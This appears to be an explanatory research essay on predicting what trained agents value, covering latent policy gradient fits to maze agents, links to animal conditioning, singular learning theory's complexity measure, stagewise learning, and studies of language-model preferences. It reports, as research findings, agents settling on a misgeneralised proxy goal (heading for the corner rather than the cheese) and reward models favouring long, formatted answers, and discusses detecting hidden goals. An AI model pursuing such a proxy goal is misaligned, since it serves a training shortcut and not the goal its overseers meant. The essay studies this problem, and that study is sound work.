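Distractors change the direction of learning. If the agent reaches the goal g with probability p_g and the distractor d with probability p_d, the latent variables move along

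(1 − p_g)Sᵀφ_g − p_d Sᵀφ_d.

Training now also lowers the value of the distractor's features, and lowers it more if the agent often goes to the distractor. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red diamond, training's push to value red almost disappears once the agent nearly always reaches one object or the other. The equations therefore predict that an old preference will fade if the old object is present in later mazes but earns no reward.

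### Which features count as similar

The formula for the end of a stage also shows how training on one object affects the value of another. If all values start at zero, then after training on a goal φ, an object φ′ has the value

(1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

SSᵀ therefore acts as a table of similarities between features, as judged from the agents' behaviour. These are the fitted entries for three of the ten features:

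| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 4.516 | −0.414 | 0.352 |
| **Cross** | −0.414 | 8.882 | −0.792 |
| **Diamond** | 0.352 | −0.792 | 3.500 |

The diagonal entries work like learning rates. The entry for cross is 8.882 and the entry for red is 4.516, so training on a red cross raises the value of cross about twice as much as the value of red. The entry for black is only 1.585, so for an agent trained on a black cross, about 87% of the goal's value should come from its shape. The off-diagonal entries represent confusion between features. For example, the entry of −0.792 means that training on diamonds makes crosses slightly less attractive.

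No agent trained on hollow diamonds, so the diagonal entry for that shape never affects a prediction and the data cannot determine it. Its low value therefore does not support Brown and Young's description of the hollow diamond as the weakest shape. The data also cannot determine the diagonal entries for green and for circles, for the same reason.

### A worked example

The fitted value of τ is 0.698, so a stage ends when the goal's value reaches 1/0.698 = 1.433. At that value, the simulated agent reaches the goal 81% of the time. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose w₀ = 0 and every stage runs until learning stops.

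For an agent trained only on red crosses, the goal's similarity to itself is 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.570. The similarity of cross to the goal is 8.882 − 0.414 = 8.468, and that of red is 4.516 − 0.414 = 4.102. The final values are

- cross = 1.433 × 8.468/12.570 = 0.97
- red = 1.433 × 4.102/12.570 = 0.47.

Now suppose the agent trains on red diamonds first. The red diamond's similarity to itself is 4.516 + 3.500 + 2 × 0.352 = 8.720, and the same calculation gives

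- red = 1.433 × 4.868/8.720 = 0.80
- diamond = 1.433 × 3.852/8.720 = 0.63
- cross = 1.433 × (−1.206)/8.720 = −0.20.

When this agent meets its first red cross, it already values it at 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. That leaves a gap of 0.83 to close instead of 1.43. At the end of the second stage,

- cross = −0.20 + 0.83 × 8.468/12.570 = 0.36
- red = 0.80 + 0.83 × 4.102/12.570 = 1.07
- diamond = 0.63 + 0.83 × (−0.440)/12.570 = 0.60.

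The value of cross ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97, an example of value inhibition. About two-thirds of the shortfall comes from the smaller gap, and the rest from feature confusion, which put cross at −0.20 before the second stage began. The value of red strengthens, ending at 1.07 instead of 0.47. The value of diamond persists almost unchanged because the second stage has no diamonds and affects their value only through slight confusion with red and cross.

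The same arithmetic gives the values for other pipelines:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The agent values crosses at 0.82 if it trains on them first and at 0.36 if it trains on them second, which is the order effect that Brown and Young observed. But if it trains on blue diamonds first, it learns to value crosses almost as much as it would with no earlier training, and it keeps its preferences for blue and for diamonds.

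The value of a single feature is partly arbitrary, because every object has exactly one colour and one shape. Raising all colour values by some amount and lowering all shape values by the same amount leaves every choice unchanged. Predicting choices between two objects avoids this problem. When offered a blue cross and a red ring, the agent trained only on red crosses should take the blue cross in 63% of the episodes in which it reaches either object, while the agent that trained on red diamonds first should take it in only 35%.

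Setting w₀ to zero makes the effect look smaller than it is in the fitted model. The fitted w₀ is −0.372, so agents start with a slight aversion to every feature. With this value, cross ends at 1.63 after training on red crosses alone and at 0.28 if red diamonds come first.

### The same equation in animal learning

Brown and Young note that their method strongly resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning, which psychologists developed in the 1970s. That model explains, among other findings, blocking, the animal counterpart of value inhibition. Leon Kamin first demonstrated blocking in rats. Until then, researchers had assumed that an animal would learn about any cue that came shortly before a reward. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that blocking ruled this out. Later experiments showed that an animal does learn about a newly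 added cue if the reward changes at the same time.

*How common is a common error term?* gives the model's equation as

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

Here ΔV is the change in the strength of one cue's association with the reward, and λ is the maximum strength the reward can support. ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the reward. All the cues share one prediction error, so when one cue already predicts the reward, the others gain little strength.

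Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, writes the same rule for a whole list of cues x at once. The weights w change by αx(r − w · x), where r is the reward. The gradient from the maze model takes the same form after a small rearrangement:

∇J = τp(1 − p) × (1/τ − v) × Sᵀφ.

The ceiling 1/τ replaces the reward, Sᵀφ replaces the cues, and the learning rate becomes τp(1 − p), which varies with how undecided the agent is.

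The worked example therefore shows a partial form of blocking. In Kamin's design, the animal first learns about one cue alone until it fully expects the reward. The maze agent first learns about a red diamond, so red receives only part of the goal's value and cross can still gain some. Pavlov had already found a related effect, overshadowing, in which an animal learns mostly about the more salient of two simultaneous cues. Red and diamond divide the value in the same way during the first stage.

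The Rescorla-Wagner model also predicts an effect that nobody has looked for in mazes. If an animal learns about two cues separately and then receives the usual reward after both together, it expects more reward than it gets, and its response to each cue weakens. Gershman describes experiments that found this effect, called overexpectation. For a maze agent trained on red diamonds and then black crosses, the simplified equations give a red cross a value of 1.84, above the ceiling of 1.43. A third stage that rewards the agent for reaching red crosses should therefore lower the value of cross from 1.03 to 0.76 and of red from 0.81 to 0.68. This prediction may be wrong because the maze agent, unlike the animal, would still receive all the reward it had learned to expect. The predicted decline comes entirely from the entropy term, which may not describe real agents well when their values are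 this high.

Known failures of the Rescorla-Wagner model suggest other places to look for errors. In latent inhibition, an animal that has repeatedly encountered a cue without reward is slower to learn about it later. The model predicts no change, because without a reward there is no prediction error. In backward blocking, an animal learns about two cues together, then about one of them alone, and its response to the absent cue weakens.

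Gershman shows that the Kalman filter can explain both effects by tracking how uncertain the learner is about each cue and how its beliefs about different cues are related. When the reward has no noise, the filter's update has the same form as the projection in the maze model, with SSᵀ in place of the filter's table of uncertainties. But the filter revises its table after every observation, whereas SSᵀ stays fixed throughout training. If the simpler model fails on longer pipelines, letting SSᵀ change between stages would be a natural extension.

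Blocking is also less reliable than the equation implies. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* found no blocking in adults navigating a virtual water maze, and reports that Maes and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 15 experiments. Soto replied that many of those 15 experiments used cues of the same kind, such as two visual cues, for which newer theories predict weak blocking or none. The maze agents show clear inhibition even though their cues, colour and shape, are both visual. The resemblance to animal learning is therefore useful for generating hypotheses, but evidence for inhibition in these networks has to come from testing the networks.

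### How well the predictions fit

Brown and Young measured error by comparing the predicted and observed probabilities that the agent reaches one object, the other or neither. Their loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p_observed log(p_observed / p_predicted), averaged over all agents and pairs of objects. It is zero for a perfect prediction.

They compared the full method with four altered versions. The first ignores the order of the stages, and the second uses only the last stage. The third allows no confusion between features. The fourth, the "quadratic" version, also allows no confusion but lets combinations of features have their own values. For "held-out pipelines" in the table, they fitted the parameters to three-quarters of the pipelines and tested them on the rest. For the last two columns, they fitted the parameters to a simpler kind of pipeline and tested them on a more complex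 kind.

| Version | All data | Held-out pipelines | One stage to two stages | No distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.1513 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Ignores order | 0.1534 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Quadratic | 0.1605 | 0.1637 | 0.2009 | 0.1653 |
| No feature confusion | 0.1765 | 0.1786 | 0.2069 | 0.1762 |
| Last stage only | 0.2041 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
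| Equal probabilities | 0.3679 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |

The lowest loss that any model of this kind could reach on all the data is 0.092. Brown and Young obtained this bound by fitting a separate value for every object to each agent's own choices, which takes 7,152 parameters. Assigning equal probabilities gives a loss of 0.368, and the full method reduces it to 0.151, which is 79% of the possible reduction.

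Individual predictions are still rough. For an average pair of objects, the largest error among the three probabilities is about 20 percentage points. Excluding near-ties and episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the method identifies the preferred object in 79% of pairs. Elo scores fitted to an agent's own choices did so in about 90% of pairs not used in the fitting. Some of the difference probably comes from random seeds, since the method gives the same prediction for every agent trained with the same pipeline. Brown and Young trained only one agent per pipeline, so their data can't show how much of the error is unavoidable.

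Performance on held-out pipelines is almost as good as on the data used for fitting, but this is a fairly easy test because the held-out pipelines are new arrangements of familiar objects. Predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents is much harder, since the fitted parameters contain no information about what happens when a goal changes. The loss rises to 0.185, which is still about half the loss from assigning equal probabilities. The distractor test is also a harder test, because the equation for distractors follows from the choice rule and worked with parameters fitted entirely to agents that had never encountered a distractor. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* presents these results as an initial demonstration of assumptions A3, that training information is enough for a forecast, and A4, that the forecasts hold for new pipelines.

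### Memory matters more than order

The comparison strongly supports the idea that agents carry preferences over from earlier stages. Using only the last stage raises the loss from 0.151 to 0.204. Ignoring the order of the stages raises it only to 0.153, and on held-out pipelines the full method and the version that ignores order differ by less than the standard error of either figure. Knowing which objects these agents trained on is enough to predict most of their choices.

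Order matters somewhat more in the one-stage to two-stage test. The full method, the version without order and the last-stage version should all make the same prediction for an agent with a single stage, so fitting them to one-stage agents should give them nearly the same parameters. They should then differ only in how they combine stages. Including the earlier stage without its order lowers the loss from 0.264 to 0.202, and adding the order lowers it to 0.185. When the outer loop can also use two-stage agents, the version without order can apparently compensate for most of the missing order information by adjusting its similarities between features.

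Two-stage pipelines with a shared feature show real order effects, even though the overall gain in prediction is small. These pipelines are only part of the data, and Brown and Young suspect that their equations don't fully capture the effect. The projection account explains inhibition and order effects neatly, but a model without any sequence of projections predicts the agents' choices almost as well. The account is therefore less secure than the broader finding about memory.

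### What the method needs to know in advance

Brown and Young could list the ten features because they had drawn the objects themselves. Eight latent variables predicted the choices as well as ten, but someone still has to describe each object in terms that match what the agent responds to. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on yellow lines, and some relied on the red grid while others relied on the green one. A single feature called "yellow" would not have distinguished between these agents.

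The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. An agent that pursued red crosses but neither other red objects nor other crosses would break this assumption. Brown and Young estimated how much error the assumption adds by fitting separate feature values to each agent. This gave a loss of 0.125, compared with 0.092 when every object could have its own value. More of the full method's remaining error therefore comes from adding up feature values (0.033) than from predicting them from the training history (0.027). The quadratic version, which drops the assumption, does better than the additive version without feature confusion but worse than the full method. Brown and Young did not test a version with both feature confusion and feature combinations, which might do better than either.

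Finally, the simulation requires a description of what training rewards. In the mazes, this is always one object with a known colour and shape. Much of a language model's training has no such description. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* lists learning from human feedback and DPO among the methods for which the equations still have to be worked out. Even in the mazes, the description omits the length of training. Every real stage lasted 3 million steps and every simulated stage lasts 100, so the fitted parameters cannot be used to predict what would happen if one stage were a thousand times longer than the next.

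## Learning in stages, from simple to complex policies

Latent policy gradients predicts what an agent will value after a training stage ends. It doesn't describe the policies the agent passes through on the way, or what the agent would pursue if training stopped early. The study of loss geometry, the other strand of developmental interpretability, addresses those questions. Its main idea is that a learner adopts a simple solution first and switches to a more complex one, often abruptly, once it has enough data to justify the change. Elliott and colleagues tested this idea on a small reinforcement-learning agent in January 2026 and revised the work in November. Other researchers have taken similar measurements in language models.

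### Measuring how complex a solution is

In a regular statistical model, such as a straight line fitted to a set of points, every setting of the parameters gives a different prediction. Neural networks are singular, which means that many settings of their weights compute the same function. The number of parameters is a fair measure of complexity for a regular model but can be far too high for a singular one.

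Singular learning theory measures complexity by how much the weights can move without making the model worse. Suppose a network has reached the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. The nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher occupy some volume, and as ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

If a model has one parameter w and its loss is w², the allowed settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ = 1/4. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. A regular model with d parameters always has λ = d/2, but redundancy lowers λ. For example, if the loss is (u + v)², u can rise while v falls by the same amount, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A solution with a high coefficient is complex in the sense that it works only if many weights have nearly the right values.

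### Why a worse policy can win for a while

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and shifts probability towards the settings that do well on the data, which in reinforcement learning are episodes. Elliott and colleagues define the loss of an episode as the best expected return from its starting position minus the return the agent actually got. A policy's average loss is its regret, G. After n episodes, the learner gives each setting a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(−nG), with G estimated from the episodes. Earlier versions of the agent produced those episodes, so each one counts for more if the policy being evaluated would have been more likely to produce it.

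How much probability ends up around a particular solution depends on its regret and on how much room there is around it. Settings whose regret exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n lose nearly all their probability. The volume of the remaining settings is about (1/n)^λ, so the total probability of the region is roughly proportional to e^(−nG) × n^(−λ). The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this total:

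F = nG + λ log n.

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The formula omits smaller terms, including the effect of the starting probabilities. Since n grows much faster than log n, complexity can determine which region the learner favours when there are few episodes, but regret eventually determines it.

Let the simple policy have regret G₁ and coefficient λ₁, and let the complex policy have a lower regret G₂ and a higher coefficient λ₂. Setting their free energies equal gives the number of episodes n* at which the preference switches:

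n* / log n* = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂).

Suppose, for example, that the coefficients differ by 20 and the regrets by 0.05. The right-hand side is then 400, so n* is about 3,230. After 1,000 episodes, extra regret adds 50 to the simple policy's free energy and extra complexity adds 138 to the complex policy's, so the simple policy has lower free energy. After 10,000 episodes, the figures are 500 and 184, so the complex policy does. The switch is sudden because probability depends exponentially on free energy. Ignoring the smaller terms, the odds favor the simple policy by about 80 to 1 at 3,130 episodes and the complex policy by about the same at 3,330.

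If both policies earn the same reward in training, as with the mouse whose cheese is always in the corner, the difference in regret is zero and no amount of data causes a switch. A small difference may not cause one either. With the same complexity gap of 20 and a million episodes, the simpler policy remains favoured as long as its regret is less than about 0.0003 higher. Elliott and colleagues therefore say that goal misgeneralisation is arguably an example of this trade-off between complexity and regret, and warn that a finite training run may favour a simpler, misaligned policy over an optimal one.

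### A mouse in an empty grid

To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues simplified the cheese-in-the-corner mazes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The mouse moves in an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the reward shrinks by a factor γ for each extra step. In a fraction α of episodes the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, and in the rest it is in the top left corner. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret of any policy exactly.

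The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers. It learns with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that is simpler than PPO and has no critic. Each update uses 9,600 episodes, and a full run has about 8,100 updates.

The agents settled on one policy for a long time, then changed to another quite quickly. Elliott and colleagues trained 25 agents with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, because most runs with these settings showed two transitions. They estimated the coefficient at several points in each phase.

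| Policy | Behaviour | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner | Heads for the top left corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

At each transition, regret fell and the coefficient rose sharply, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". This fits the theory well, and the result is not trivial, because a measure of complexity need not jump when performance does. The coefficient is also not just a rescaling of regret, because the amount it rose for a given fall in regret differed between the two transitions, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference (p ≈ 0.0001). It does not reflect the overall size of the weights either, which grew throughout training without steps.

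Stopping training during the corner phase would leave an agent with a misgeneralised goal, even though the cheese had been scattered in 60% of its training episodes. In this case, more training fixed the problem.

### What moves the transitions

Elliott and colleagues also trained agents with twelve combinations of α and γ, using 14 or 15 random seeds for each. A lower γ punishes slow routes more heavily. Taking 20 steps instead of 10 lowers the return by about 0.20 when γ = 0.97, but by only 0.09 when γ = 0.99. The coin-flip policy wastes moves by bumping into walls, so a lower γ should increase its regret and bring the first transition forward. It did. The number of updates before the agents adopted the corner policy closely followed

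−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

with an R² of 0.993. For α = 0.5, this gives about 670 updates when γ = 0.97, 920 when γ = 0.98 and 1,670 when γ = 0.99.

The effect of the cheese's placement is harder to reconcile with the theory. Elliott and colleagues expected a higher α to increase the incentive to leave the coin-flip policy, but in the fitted equation, raising α by 0.1 delays the transition by about 69 updates. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the agents skipped the corner policy and went straight from coin-flipping to seeking the cheese. This makes more sense, because a policy built around the corner is worth less when the cheese is usually elsewhere.

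In every run, the coefficient also declined gradually during the second half of the cheese phase, though the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to training that finds simpler ways to represent the same policy. The coefficient is therefore a property of the weights, and two agents that act identically can have different coefficients.

The coefficient could be useful when behaviour doesn't show which policy an agent has learned. One analysis estimated it using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the corner policy and the cheese policy both have zero regret. The transition between them often still appeared as a spike or a change of slope in the estimates. A tester who never moved the cheese might thus detect that something had changed inside the agent. But these estimates varied much more between seeds than the ordinary ones, so the result is promising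 but is not yet a test for hidden goals.

### Stages in language models

The closest language-model counterpart predates the grid experiment. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters to predict text. They estimated the coefficient throughout training and divided training into five stages, using plateaus in the coefficient's curve as boundaries. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure that matched these stages.

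Most of the stages matched a recognisable change in the model. It first learned which token tends to follow which, then common phrases of several tokens. Over the next two stages it formed an induction circuit, a mechanism for continuing repeated text. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier, the circuit helps the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated training with other seeds. They also trained a transformer with 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It began by giving the best answer possible without using the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kinds of problem it had met in training.

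In 2025 George Wang and colleagues refined the method by calculating the coefficient for one part of a network at a time. Elliott and colleagues write that this let Wang's team see attention heads, which carry information between tokens, take on different roles during training. Like Hoogland and colleagues, Wang's team worked with small transformers.

Clear stages become harder to find in larger models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the coefficient for Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the coefficient rose smoothly during training. Their first checkpoint came after 2,000 updates, so they would have missed any earlier stages. A large model may also learn so many things at overlapping times that individual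 steps blur together. No one has demonstrated an equivalent of the grid's staircase in a large language model.

Evidence on the reinforcement-learning stage is even thinner. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) fits a three-phase curve to the training rewards of three language models, with an R² of at least 0.91. The phases differ in how fast the reward improves, so a model could go through all three while refining a single strategy. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined the internal changes that GRPO made to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The changes were concentrated in the middle layers, where training improved features the model already had without forming new higher-order abstractions. That resembles refinement more than the grid agent's switches from one policy to another. Neither paper measured the coefficient, and Elliott and colleagues list the reinforcement learning of language models as a future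 application.

### Is gradient descent close enough to Bayesian learning?

A single theory may cover both settings because maze agents and language models are both singular models. The free energy formula applies to regret in maze agents and to prediction error in language models, so both should progress from simple, poor solutions to complex, good ones. But Kosoy's objection to the original programme also applies to both, because the formula describes a Bayesian learner, not gradient descent.

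A Bayesian learner considers all possible settings of the weights at once and can shift probability from one region to a distant one. Gradient descent changes a single setting in small steps, so it may never reach a better solution that lies behind a barrier. Elliott and colleagues do not settle how the two are related, but they use the Bayesian theory to make qualitative predictions about gradient descent and test them.

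Their figures also show why the predictions can only be qualitative. In the 25 runs, the coefficient rose by about 98 at the first transition. Under the coin-flip policy, the mouse takes roughly four unnecessary moves on its way to the corner, which adds about 0.03 to the policy's regret, counting only the 40% of episodes that always have the cheese there. The formula then puts the switch at no more than about 34,000 episodes, or four updates, but the real agents needed around a thousand updates. For the formula to give the right time, the coefficients would have to differ by nearly 200 times as much as estimated. The estimates may well be too low, but the slow, local movement of gradient descent is at least as likely an explanation.

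Work on other small systems gives the analogy some support. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work on small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, in which Bayesian inference and gradient descent both went through sudden transitions between ways of encoding the data. Attempts to steer training provide more direct support. *Patterning* (2026) describes an experiment that sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model by giving some training data more weight. In a bracket-matching task, the same approach selected which of two algorithms a network learned, by targeting the algorithms' coefficients. These interventions rely on the assumption that gradient descent finds solutions the Bayesian learner would favour, so their success is evidence for it, at least at this scale.

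They also answer part of a common criticism. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have mostly matched changes in the coefficient to known events after training, and nobody has yet predicted a transition. Speeding up a circuit that researchers already know about goes further than matching changes after training, but it doesn't show that they can predict an unknown one.

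Pretraining also makes the formula harder to apply to language models. The formula omits the term for the learner's initial probabilities, which is reasonable when n is large. But a pretrained model's initial probabilities are far from neutral, and the reinforcement-learning stage may be short, so the omitted term could matter more than the two in the formula. The model may already contain a complex solution that needs only slight reinforcement, so reinforcement learning might not start with a simple one.

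### Do the theorem's conditions hold?

Elliott and colleagues proved their result for tasks in which no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting point. Any task without randomness meets this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy. In a task with randomness, a lucky episode can earn more than the best expected return, and then the proof does not apply.

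Language models meet this condition fairly well when a fixed rule scores their answers, because their environment then involves no randomness. But when an agent browses websites or talks to people, the same action can have different results. The theorem for reinforcement learning would also have to be extended to cover the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point, because the theorem gives each episode a fixed score, whereas this penalty depends on the policy that produced the episode.

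The grid experiment does not meet all the conditions either. The theorem requires the policy to be an analytic function of the weights, a strong form of smoothness. The mouse's network doesn't satisfy this because it uses rectified linear units, whose output has a kink at zero. Many language models use smoother units that would qualify. The coin-flip and corner policies are also not optimal, and for such policies the formula needs an extra condition that researchers must check case by case. A version that uses the true regret instead of its estimate avoids this condition but still applies only at a local minimum, and a plateau in training could be a place where the slope is very small rather than a local minimum.

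Urdshals and colleagues consider the assumption of independent data a severe weakness for text, since each word depends on those before it. Treating every chunk of pretraining text as one data point largely avoids the problem. But they acknowledge that their framework has yet to explain any of the abilities that models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The trade-off may still exist in language models, but evidence for it there has to come from experiments because the theorem alone does not guarantee it.

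### Can anyone measure the coefficient in a large model?

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it. They usually make many small, random changes to the trained weights, with one pull towards low loss and another towards the starting point, and record how much the loss rises on average. A larger rise indicates a higher λ. The estimate depends on the strength of the two pulls and the size of the steps, which researchers have to choose.

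For Pythia models with millions to billions of parameters, this procedure gave coefficients in the hundreds. Urdshals and colleagues consider these values unrealistic for networks of that size and list them among the method's serious problems. They also say that the theoretically justified setting for one of the pulls is too weak to give stable estimates. They therefore compare checkpoints only within a single model, hoping that any bias stays constant through training.

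An independent check gives some reason to trust such comparisons. A more complex solution should need more precise weights, so a model with a higher coefficient should tolerate less rounding. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models more and more coarsely until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Over a large part of training, the precision a model needed was nearly linear in its estimated coefficient (R² of 0.98 or more). The estimates evidently contain information about complexity, even if their scale is wrong. They are also practical to compute, since one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single processor.

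*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* describes a more demanding test. The team first disabled components of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, and observed the effects to identify the 26 components it uses to match brackets. This step did not use geometry. They then compared each component's geometry with its importance across 154 checkpoints.

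They found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions, so it was sampling far from the solution it was supposed to measure. When they used the sampler's usual settings to keep it closer, the estimate reflected only those settings. They instead restricted the changes to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

With this correction, changes in a component's curvature, the main ingredient of the coefficient nearby, did follow changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. But replacing the component's own history of importance with the typical history across the model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all components shared. At the end of training, ranking components by their estimated coefficients gave much the same order as ranking them by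 the effect of disabling them (a correlation of 0.64), but only for artificial strings of brackets. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was 0.16. The coefficient can thus follow the overall course of a large model's training, but it is a much less reliable guide to when a particular mechanism forms.

### Complexity does not identify a goal

Even a perfect measurement would give only one number for a whole policy. A mouse that always went to the bottom right corner would presumably have about the same coefficient as one that always went to the top left. In the grid, Elliott and colleagues knew what the policy did in each phase because they examined the policies directly.

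In that experiment, a new stage of complexity happened to bring a new goal. The stages in language models are stages of skill, such as learning common phrases or copying repeated text, and a model can acquire these skills without any change in what it would choose. An agent's goal can also change while its complexity stays about the same, as might happen if it came to prefer rings to crosses. The grid's transitions do not conflict with value persistence, because scattering the cheese penalised agents that kept going to the corner.

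The work closest to preferences uses related mathematics to trace them to training data. If learning happens in stages, a training example's influence should depend on the stage. For example, text that teaches common word pairs may matter a great deal early on and very little later. Researchers measure influence with susceptibilities, which estimate how some property of a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. They calculate these estimates by making small random changes to the model's weights, as they do for the coefficient. The experiments in *Patterning* reweighted the data once, at the start of training, but reweighting it as the model develops is still only planned.

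*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, the kind of network that scores a language model's answers during training. Reward models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. Length and formatting are a proxy much like the corner, although a looser one, since people in open datasets chose the longer answer only 56% to 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculated how each training pair affected the bias, reweighted the pairs accordingly and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when style favoured the wrong answer but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when style favoured the right one, and overall accuracy barely changed. The same pair weights also reduced the bias in models of 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and partly reduced it in a model from another family.

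The experiment changed which answers a large network scores highly by working backwards from the network to its data. This method needs a trained model to examine, so it can correct a model's preferences but does not yet predict them from a description of the training alone. A reward model also only scores answers, so the change would affect a language model's choices only indirectly, through what later training reinforced.

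## Whether language models have preferences regular enough to model

Evidence for assumptions A1 (there is structure outside training) and A2 (a few variables capture it) has to come from a language model's choices. In the mazes, preference scores predicted held-out choices with 89.73% accuracy. The same test works for language models, with written options in place of objects.

Preferences need a harder test in a language model than in a maze agent. A maze agent always sees its options in the same kind of picture, whereas a language model may meet the same choice in a survey question, a news article or a coding task. Preference scores that predict held-out answers to one questionnaire might describe only how the model answers that questionnaire. To describe the model more generally, the scores should also predict its choices when the wording, the order of the options and the surrounding task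 change.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and few comparisons so far.

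They then gave each outcome a mean score μ and a variance s², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve in the maze studies. The variances let some outcomes produce less predictable choices than others. If two means differ by one point and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, it does so 69% of the time.

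The fitted scores predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences. The largest had them in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Linear readouts of a model's internal activity could also predict the scores, which suggests that the scores reflect something inside the model and don't just summarize its answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

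Different large models had similar scores, perhaps because they had learned from overlapping text. If so, training data shape preferences in a consistent way, which is encouraging for A3.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. This is not comparable with the lower figure for mazes, because many of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, so some pairs may have had an obvious answer.

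### What a forced answer hides

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the spelling and phrasing, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. The scores stayed highly correlated across these changes.

The order of the options was more of a problem. When two outcomes had similar scores, some models kept answering with the same letter, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the model has to pick one option. They average the answers over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" is counted as evenly split between the two outcomes. This improved held-out accuracy for many models.

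The improvement supports their interpretation, but averaging also discards a regularity that matters in practice, because a choice usually comes in only one order. A model that always takes the first option behaves very differently from one that picks at random. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes earlier work by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who randomised the order of survey answers. The models' answers then became nearly balanced, so answer position had accounted for much of the apparent difference between models.

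A more damaging criticism is that Mazeika and colleagues gave the models no neutral answer. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o compared saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model's answers again ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

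That answer is hard to reconcile with a ten-to-one valuation, though the two studies calculated their results differently, and the model may have learned to answer "no preference" on sensitive subjects. The original question is also ambiguous because it asks about states of the world. News that an American has survived malaria implies that an American caught malaria, which is unusual and perhaps worrying, so a low score for that outcome need not mean that the model places a low value on American lives. The model's forced choices may still be predictable, but if they only break ties, they are a poor guide to what the model would pursue if it could decline to choose.

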